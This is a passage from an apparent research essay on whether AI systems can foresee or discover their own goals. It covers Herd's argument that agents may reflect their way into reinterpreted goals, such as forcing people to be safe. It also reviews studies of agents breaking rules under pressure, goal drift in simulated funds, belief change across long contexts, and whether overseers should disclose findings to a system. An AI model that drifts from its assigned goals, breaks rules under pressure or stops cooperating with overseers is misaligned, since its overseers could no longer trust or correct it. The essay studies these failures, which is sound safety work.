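This is correct if 30 per cent means the chance of poor reflection *among systems that introspect poorly*, and 60 per cent is conditional in the same way, but the essay does not specify this. If the three figures are separate guesses, multiplying them assumes that the conditions are independent, which is unlikely. A weak system will tend to be bad at both introspection and reflection, and easier for people to understand. Suppose 60 per cent of poor introspectors also reflect poorly, and people understand 75 per cent of those systems better than the systems understand themselves. The result is 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.75, or about 11 per cent. With no assumption about how the conditions are related, the three guesses allow anything from 0 to 25 per cent.

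The conditions could also conflict. According to the essay, if a system's goals are a tangle of competing drives, people may not understand them either. The third condition would then fail in some of the cases where the system is most ignorant of its own goals.

The author calls the figures very quick guesses and the essay speculative, and expects a higher result for weaker systems or if developers deliberately keep systems uninformed. For present models, the first two guesses look low. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of their own past behaviour, the models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did. A different model's predictions from the same records had a correlation of 0.28. However, those tests covered everyday tendencies, and a future system might notice its own plan to take control much more easily than a tendency to give in to users.

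An overseer who wants to know whether she can trust a sincere answer should also leave out the third factor, because a system that can neither introspect nor reflect well may answer wrongly whether or not researchers know better. Leaving it out raises the share from 4.5 to 7.5 per cent by the essay's figures, minus any systems that learn their goals by experiment.

### Whether reasoning about goals would change them

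In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Seth Herd argues that capable systems will probably examine their goals unprompted. Herd imagines an agent called SuperClaude, which is well behaved, reasons at length and has some long-term memory. After sorting a batch of product reviews, it asks itself why it was doing that, and answers that it was evaluating a product because a user had asked it to. SuperClaude could stop there and hand over its results, or it could ask why it does what users ask, since an agent that misunderstands the purpose of its work may waste its effort.

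That question has no obvious answer. Developers trained SuperClaude to be helpful and harmless, to finish long tasks and to solve problems by reasoning, and these aims may not add up to one goal. SuperClaude might conclude that it wants to follow instructions, or that preventing harm matters most and requires forcing people to be safe. To decide, it may imagine what its values would imply if it were in charge of the world, which is very different from any situation in its training.

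Herd doubts that ordinary training would prevent this. A model that abandons its task during training gets a low score, which discourages it from changing goals. But once it stops doing so, low scores no longer strengthen its resistance to changing goals, so that resistance may be only just enough for the situations it met in training.

One commenter replied that reasoning about a goal need not change it. The commenter said that people can ask why they get thirsty, and can put other goals ahead of thirst, but still feel thirsty and cannot decide to stop. The commenter also thought that developers had trained models so heavily to follow instructions that a model could hardly reason its way out of doing so. Herd answered that hunger strikers do reason about their goals, and that some have died for goals they adopted. Herd also changed "changing" to "re-interpreting" in many places in the essay.

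They disagree partly because "goal" can mean either a persistent urge or whatever explains an agent's choices. The striker still has the urge to drink, but it no longer explains her choices. Those choices matter more to an overseer than the urge does.

What Herd still has to show depends on whether reflection reveals a goal or changes it. If SuperClaude only discovers a dangerous goal it already had, Herd has to show that ordinary training leaves such goals in the system and that discovering them makes it act differently. If reflection changes the goal, Herd has to show that a conclusion reached in one chain of reasoning still affects choices in later tasks, for example through the system's memory. The commenter has to show that the urge to follow instructions would still govern the model's choices after reflection, because an urge that survives but is overridden would not be reassuring.

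Researchers could have one copy of a model reason at length about its goals, then give that copy and one that had not done so the same choices in unfamiliar situations. Any difference would show that reflection had an effect. If both copies made the same bad choice, the disposition behind it would not have depended on reflection. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment that directly tested the effects of reasoning about goals.

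### What models say they would do and what they do

Several experiments have compared what models say about a situation with what they do when they are in it.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes a test in which agents first stated how committed they were to following their rules. A second model scored each statement from 1 to 5. Every statement scored at least 4, and the averages for the three models tested were between 4.90 and 4.98. Under pressure, the agents then broke the rules in 2.9 per cent of runs for Gemma, 5.5 per cent for DeepSeek and 6.2 per cent for GLM. Every agent had promised to comply, so the promises could not be used to predict which agents would break the rules. Asking a more specific question, such as what the policy requires in a given scenario, might have worked better.

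*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests whether models act on their own moral judgments under pressure. A model first judges as an observer whether an action is wrong, and then has to act in the same scenario. Each scenario also has a version without pressure, which helps separate the effect of pressure from other inconsistency. Models sometimes took actions they had judged to be wrong, and the paper attributes the difference between models to the later stages of training. A model could judge an action wrong and still correctly predict that it would take it, so this isn't quite a failure of foresight. But it shows why an overseer should not treat a model's moral judgment as a forecast of its behavior.

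What people say about themselves can also differ from what they do. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models and 47 people answered a questionnaire about their values and then made decisions in a set of scenarios. For both groups, the stated values only weakly matched those shown in the decisions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites research in which people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas similar to the trolley problem did not predict what they did in real ones. Other research found that people's answers diverged more from their behaviour when the description of the situation gave less context.

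Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether a model's answers were really about itself. When models saw the exact test questions, their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour at least as well as their answers about themselves did, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.24. Other models' answers about themselves predicted the tested model's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.35. The best predictor was the other models' average behaviour, at 0.53, which can be measured without asking the tested model anything.

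They suggest an explanation that, if correct, would mean unforeseen objectives are common. A model might learn to report something about a single answer, which it works out in one pass through its network. But no single pass works out how often the model gives in to users across a hundred topics, so it may not have that information to report.

Testing the model in similar, invented scenarios was not a reliable substitute. On a test of extreme misbehaviour by agents, such as blackmail, the model's behaviour in these scenarios correlated with its measured behaviour at 0.56, compared with 0.19 for its self-reports. Across all nine tests, however, the correlation for the invented scenarios was only 0.14.

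Some evidence is more encouraging. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used models' probability estimates to predict their decisions, and vice versa. For the most capable models, the predictions explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation even when the subject or the framing was new. Weaker models were much less consistent, so stronger models may be easier to predict across settings. But the study was about beliefs rather than goals, and an outside observer made the predictions, so it does not show that the models could have foreseen their own decisions.

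### Goals that drift during long tasks

A system's behaviour can also change gradually while it works. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt assigned a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, while emails and news articles pressed for higher profits. They measured drift as

drift = share of budget invested as instructed without pressure − the same share with pressure.

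If an agent put 80 per cent of its budget into low-emission companies without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift was 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal, drift after 30 trading quarters ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those told to make profits. Telling agents to ignore every other aim greatly reduced drift. In a harder version, agents had to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profits.

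At the end, Arike and colleagues asked the agents what goal they were following. In the hardest version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini named it in a large majority of runs. The models that had drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong goal, so the self-reports were useful. But the agents may have inferred their answers from the trades they could see. They also answered after drifting, so the result does not show that they could have predicted the drift.

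In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These barely drifted over 30 quarters of pressure. But when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, many continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

Some of the newer models recognised the right goal but did not fully pursue it. They invested new money correctly but kept shares that they should have sold. If an overseer had asked about their goal, they would probably have given the right answer, so the question that revealed GPT-4o mini's problem might not have revealed theirs. They may have been partly confused, because GPT-5 mini followed the goal much better when the prompt explicitly stated that the whole budget included shares it already held.

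In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured models' opinions and actions separately. They asked the models about moral, safety or political questions and gave them tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. After the models debated another model or read long texts, the researchers repeated the measurements.

| Model and activity | Stated positions that changed | Actions that changed |
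|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |

When one model tried to persuade another, stated opinions changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Someone who monitored only Claude's opinions would have underestimated how much its actions had changed. A model's answer after two rounds could therefore be a poor guide to what it would do after ten.

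Both studies of drift gave agents their goals in a prompt rather than through training, so the experiments show how easily a situation can redirect an agent from a prompted goal, but not whether a trained goal would be as easy to change.

### Whether to tell a system what its overseers have found

If overseers discover a goal that a system doesn't know it has, they have to decide whether to tell it. They could state the finding in its prompt, with evidence it can check, or withhold test results from it. They could also train it to introspect, or give it more or less opportunity to reflect.

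One reason to tell a system about its goals is that both sides could then negotiate. *The Case for Satiating Cheaply Satisfied AI Preferences* argues that some unintended preferences are easy to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. For instance, overseers could easily give high scores to a system that wants only those. The argument applies only if satisfying the preference leaves the system useful and does not make it more ambitious. Another reason is that, if Herd is right, a capable system will examine its goals anyway, and its overseers may prefer to be present when it does.

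The main reason against telling a system its goal is that it may then pursue that goal more consistently. The system may also have been cooperating because it expected its overseers to trust it, and it could stop once it learns that they do not. That would be a serious loss if the system was helping with safety research.

Telling a system about a bad goal could also strengthen that goal. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes earlier research in which training on invented documents about misaligned AI made models misbehave more, while documents about well-behaved AI seemed to help. A sentence in a prompt influences a model much less than training does. But overseers who have misread their experiments may persuade the system that it has a goal it never had, much as people defended a photograph they had not chosen.

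Training a system to reflect involves a similar trade-off. Developers could see and respond to some of its conclusions before release, but they could not cover every line of reasoning it might follow later. Reflection might also stabilize its goals, because an agent that has decided what matters most has a reason to protect that decision. Herd once hoped this would preserve good goals, but now thinks an agent would probably re-examine its goals before committing to them.

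*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training on more kinds of decisions in more contexts, so that fewer situations are new to the system. It warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a system that reasons well. A related risk is that a model told during training that some narrow misbehaviour is allowed, and does not make it misaligned, would find it harder to recognise real misalignment from its own conduct.

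To reduce some of these risks, overseers should record the system's own answer before they tell it anything, as Hanna's tutor did. They could then inform a few isolated copies and give them the same tasks as uninformed ones. If the informed copies pursue the goal more often, telling them has changed their behaviour as well as their beliefs, and the overseers can find that out before they inform the version that customers use.
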